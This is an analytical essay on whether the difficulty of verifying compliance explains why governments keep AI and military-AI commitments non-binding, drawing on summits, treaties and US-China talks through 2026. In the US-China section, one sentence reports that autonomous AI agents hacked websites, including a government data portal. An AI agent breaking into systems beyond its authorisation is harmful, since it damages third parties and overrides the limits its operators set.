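What governments do is usually better evidence of their motives than what they say, especially where rival explanations predict different conduct. The verification explanation makes four predictions:

1. Governments sign unverified pledges readily, because a text that nobody means to check avoids the problem that kept them from a treaty.
2. Limits become legally binding where checking compliance is easy.
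3. Negotiating records show governments dropping binding texts because nobody could verify them.
4. Commitments become firmer as the tools for checking improve.

If governments mainly want to stay free to build and use AI, and verification is not the main obstacle, they would be expected to reject even non-binding texts that get too specific, leave some easily checked conduct unregulated, and oppose binding rules without mentioning verification. There are few cases, and most involve several motives, so a failed prediction weakens the verification explanation without refuting it.

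### Refusing promises that nobody would check

At a summit on the responsible military use of AI in The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a short "call to action". The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced the longer Blueprint for Action, which around 60 countries endorsed but China did not. The blueprint created no legal obligations or inspection rights, so China declined a commitment it could have broken without being detected. Its foreign ministry pointed to China's own principles for governing AI but did not say which clause it objected to.

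The third summit, at A Coruña in Spain, attracted less support. On 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of 20 principles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. It also called for governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so a signatory could withhold anything sensitive.

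Several delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Neither the United States nor China is quoted on its own reasons.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. In an invented example, two rivals each gain 3 points a year if both restrain their military AI and 1 point if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. In any single year, each does better without restraint, whatever the other does. In a long rivalry, restraint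 can still be the better choice for each side, but only if each is likely enough to discover the other's cheating, as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

Brekelmans came closer to the verification explanation than anyone else quoted from the summit. But his dilemma discourages all restraint, including voluntary restraint, and at A Coruña two of the most important governments rejected even a declaration. They can't have thought it was pure cheap talk either, since a government that expected no consequences from signing could have signed and carried on as before.

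The United States had endorsed the Seoul text only 17 months earlier. Compliance had not become harder to check since, but Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security, which is mostly a complaint that the text was too weak. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Neither objection was about whether anyone could verify compliance.

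Later that year the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, calling for humans to remain in control. Well over a hundred countries voted in favour and fewer than ten against, but the opponents included the United States and Russia. The United States had promised human control of nuclear decisions in 2022 and reaffirmed it in the Lima statement, so it can't have opposed the resolution simply because nobody could verify such a promise. It may have disliked particular wording, or the idea of countries without nuclear weapons setting terms for those that have them.

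The pattern continued in September 2026, when 22 countries called for AI to remain under human control and for governments to share information about serious safety incidents. The United States and China did not join the call, according to Executive Digest's *22 países querem inteligência artificial ‘sob controlo humano’* (2026).

Middle powers sign unverified pledges fairly readily, as the verification explanation predicts. The two leading AI powers sign only some of them, and their choices seem to depend on who sponsored the text, how specific it was and who was in office.

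### Where governments have accepted legal obligations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a legally binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but the convention binds only those that ratify it. It requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to assess risks, and to provide remedies for people whose rights AI has violated. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each must also set up domestic oversight, but there are no international inspections.

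The convention therefore has legal force without much verification, the opposite of what one would expect if governments needed inspections before accepting an obligation. It is easier to explain as a shallow agreement, because most European parties already had human rights and data protection laws covering much of the same ground and so had little reason to worry about being cheated.

The convention's exemptions are more revealing than its duties. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. Negotiators did not need to think about verification to leave out defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts it outside the Council's remit whatever the subject. This weakens an argument that a defender of the verification explanation could make, that binding law ends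 exactly where secrets begin.

Private companies also got lenient treatment. The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government may choose to apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The United States, which took part in the talks as an observer, pressed for this kind of flexibility. A government can inspect a company on its own territory far more easily than it can inspect a foreign army. If ease of checking had determined which duties were firm, the duties on companies should have been among the firmest.

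The EU's own AI law fits the prediction better. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce the risks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and impose fines. European legislators therefore adopted a binding compute threshold where a regulator had the power to check compliance. They did so within months of the EU signing the Bletchley Declaration, which contains no threshold.

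China has also been willing to use a formal agreement. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China backed the agreement, which is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance of AI. Agreements that create intergovernmental organisations are normally treaties. Setting up an organisation gives nobody an opportunity to cheat in secret, so the case doesn't help decide between the verification explanation and most of its rivals. But it undercuts the claim that AI moves too fast for governments to conclude formal agreements about it.

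The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, contrasts with the EU law. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The federal government can subpoena American companies, and Congress could pass a law sending inspectors to their data centres. Unverifiability was therefore no reason to leave the accord without legal force. The provision for an auditor also shows that the parties thought at least some of their promises could be checked.

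Domestic cases are imperfect tests, however, because a government that suspects a company of lying can investigate and punish it. Two rival governments need verification because neither can give the other orders. Domestic politics also matters more in these cases, and Trump had spent much of September rejecting new rules for AI.

The rivalry with China also affects domestic rules. A government that can't tell whether China is restraining its laboratories may go easy on its own laboratories for fear of falling behind. In that case, a lack of international verification would have helped keep a domestic agreement voluntary, even though the domestic agreement was easy to check. But a government that just wanted its companies to win would also avoid binding rules, and the text of the agreement can't show which motive the government had.

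Nuclear weapons offer a cleaner comparison. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. It reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* noted that there was no agreed successor to New START that included China.

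Governments have decades of experience in counting missiles and bombers, so a lack of verification methods can't explain why this commitment is only a declaration. China says it rejects three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. It fears being held to a disadvantage, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the missile freeze of 1964. Inspectors could count each country's missiles, but that wouldn't settle how many it should be allowed to keep. Verification may also matter, because China has long been secretive about its nuclear forces and a treaty would require it to disclose more. The three powers evidently issue declarations even about weapons they know how to count, so a declaration about AI is weak evidence that AI commitments can't be verified.

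### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the best place to look for a case of governments abandoning a binding text because they couldn't check compliance, since binding rules have been under discussion there for years. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, which has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The protocols are legally binding, and states have repeatedly accepted them even though none provides for international inspections. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

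*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026. The group had not decided whether the agreement would be legally binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules in a relatively short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so any of the three could have blocked it.

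The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words. The parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before.

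The reported objections were about procedure and legal form. Diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying The Guardian, describes Russia as drawing out the talks to prevent stricter limits and the United States as unwilling to support legally binding rules. In earlier rounds, Russia had maintained that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, and the United States had preferred a non-binding code of conduct. No government in these four accounts objects that violations would go undetected.

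News reports are a poor substitute for the delegations' own statements, and a delegation may quibble over procedure to avoid giving its real reason. Verification would be difficult, as it is for any limit on software. But we would expect a government that wanted a ban and feared cheating to propose a way of checking compliance, as the United States did when it demanded inspections for a nuclear test ban. Governments have also said so openly when verification was their objection. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention on the grounds that it would not catch cheaters and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. No similar objection seems to have decided the outcome in Geneva.

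The experts' approach also fits poorly with the verification explanation. If governments chose a legal form according to how well they could check compliance, they would probably design the checks before arguing over the form. Instead, the experts agreed on much of what an instrument should contain, and the review conference then divided over whether it should be binding. Some governments seem to object to the legal obligation itself.

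The supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and write one without the objectors, as the governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines did in 1997 after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. InfoCom mentions observers and former military officials who think states should prepare to do this again. The resulting treaty would bind mostly countries that don't make the weapons, but those countries could sign it without an inspectorate.

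### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The verification explanation predicts that commitments will become firmer as the tools for checking them improve. This prediction is the hardest to test because the tools have improved mostly in theory. If the explanation is right, one would still expect some movement towards firmer commitments, or at least requests to test the new methods.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired the first round of a new AI dialogue in September 2026, and that officials prepared the next round within the two countries' trade consultations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also describes it as their first AI dialogue, although their officials had held talks in Geneva in 2024. The arrangement puts finance and trade officials in charge. If the aim were a verified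 limit, the talks would also need weapons inspectors and intelligence analysts.

The two governments then published their accounts of the Trump–Xi summit. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The White House gave a similar account but called AI "super intelligence", or SI, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term.

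The Chinese and American texts differ mainly on human control. In its readout, Beijing affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control" and said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces the American passage on the dialogue, which contains only the promise to exchange views, the November date and the incident channel. Beijing's sentence on human control is much broader than the one both governments published after Lima.

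Neither government defined "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would mean a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Without a definition, a government could stay silent about a serious failure and claim it wasn't an incident.

Lonergan, writing in early November, argues that these arrangements are not arms control, because they would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power between the two countries, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. She finds it more useful to treat them as confidence-building measures, which might reduce the risk that an accident leads to escalation. Bessent similarly said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency". On this reading, the governments wanted a hotline, rather than settling for one after trying to negotiate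 a limit, because each worried that the other might mistake an AI system's behaviour for a deliberate attack.

That worry was realistic, because OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would want to convince Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, thought it was unclear how either government could do that. A hotline would help them talk but would not show whether Washington's explanation was true.

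Trump cited the American lead to explain why he would go no further. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and estimated that it was at least a year ahead. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. This is strong evidence for the rival explanation that the leading country avoids limits to stay ahead. The remark about not opening up also offers some support for the verification explanation, because inspections require openness. But Trump was explaining why he didn't want to share a lead, and nothing in the remark suggests that he would have accepted a limit if inspectors could have confirmed China's compliance without learning anything else.

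Some people around the talks wanted firmer terms. Before the November round, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, set out three possible subjects in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

- The two sides could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- They could decide which incidents governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one of them failed to report.
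- They could place the talks in a wider framework that gives China a full part and lets more countries be heard.

A reporting duty with a deadline and consequences would be much firmer than anything in the September texts. Compliance would also be partly checkable, since a government whose networks were attacked could often detect that something had happened. The account is not the Chinese government's negotiating position, but it cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side as saying that the countries meant to take up specific issues in November.

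Bessent's plans were more modest. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A shared understanding of how to test models would also help with verification later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

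### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their own meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An autonomous drone attack on a single vehicle would probably break the first version but might not break the second.

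No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. The White House had not yet released a readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the summit. Trump said he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards were a good thing. When a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that they had not gone over definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

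The Shenzhen agreement covers far more than the Lima statement but commits the governments to less. An American official described an oral understanding about military decisions in general, and the Chinese side published only a general principle. Two years of research on verification had not led to a firmer form of commitment. The change of administration may explain the difference, since Biden's officials had spent about a year negotiating a sentence and Trump seems less interested in precise wording.

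In the week when Trump and Xi apparently agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, the United States was opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Neither an oral promise nor a treaty would have come with inspectors, so both would have been about equally hard to check. The United States accepted the promise, which it was free to interpret, and opposed rules that might have bound it in law. The comparison is imperfect because the Geneva rules would have covered individual weapons and involved 128 countries. Still, it suggests that the wish for freedom of action, which Lipson lists among the reasons for making agreements informal, explains the choice better than the difficulty of verification does.

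The formal dialogue between Bessent's and He's teams was separate. UDN reported that the two governments set its next round for 27 November, so it had produced nothing when the leaders met. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, still treated the content of the talks as open and proposed that they cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

Meanwhile the United States was tightening control over chips on its own. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies rent computing power. To enforce that rule, officials need to find out who is using the chips and for whom. Inspectors of a compute threshold would want the same information. The American government was expanding one of the tools that verification would need,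 but using it to hold China back.

### Which explanation each case favours

| Case | What happened | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul military summit, 2024 | China declined a non-binding text | Freedom of action, or distrust of the sponsors |
| Paris summit, 2025 | The United States and Britain declined | Light regulation for Washington; too weak a text for London |
| UN vote on nuclear command, 2025 | The United States opposed a principle it had already affirmed | Disagreement over wording or sponsorship |
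| A Coruña summit, 2026 | The United States and China declined | Freedom of action, with some support for fear of cheating |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments accepted a treaty without inspectors | Shallow terms and generous exemptions |
| EU AI law | A compute threshold became binding where a regulator could check | Verification |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Promises stayed voluntary although the government could check them | Commercial interest and the race with China |
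| Shenzhen nuclear declaration, 2026 | Three powers issued a declaration about weapons they know how to count | Disagreement over who should disarm |
| Autonomous weapons talks, 2026 | The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules | Freedom of action |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | The two governments agreed to talk and to set up a hotline | Confidence-building, and the American wish to stay ahead |

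Only the EU law clearly favours the verification explanation, and it counts as a domestic case here because EU institutions can enforce it inside the EU. But the ten rows should not count as independent evidence, because the United States appears in most of them, often under the same president. One government's dislike of binding rules could explain several of the results.

A defender of the explanation can also object that when a government refuses a non-binding text, as in most of these cases, the refusal shows only that some motive other than verification was enough to stop it that time. It doesn't show that verification was unimportant when the same government did sign. China may have refused the Seoul blueprint because it distrusted the sponsors, and still have preferred a declaration to a treaty at Bletchley because it could not check what American laboratories were doing. The refusals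 may also be a misleading sample, since governments determined to keep their freedom will refuse, while those that want limits but fear cheating will sign.

This objection is sound but limited. The refusals are evidence against the claim that governments readily sign unverified pledges, but they are weaker evidence about why the pledges governments did sign were only declarations. The Council of Europe convention and the protocols on conventional weapons are a bigger problem for the unverifiability explanation, because governments accepted legal obligations in them without inspectors. A defender of the explanation can reply that those texts required little or dealt with minor weapons, and that the explanation was always about substantial limits between rivals on the most capable AI.

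None of the ten cases involved a proposal for such a limit between the United States and China, so none could show that verification problems blocked one. If the explanation is narrowed in this way, the contrary cases no longer count against it, but it applies to hardly any cases. Bletchley, Seoul and Lima did not involve such a proposal either, unless officials considered one privately and set it aside because they could not verify compliance.
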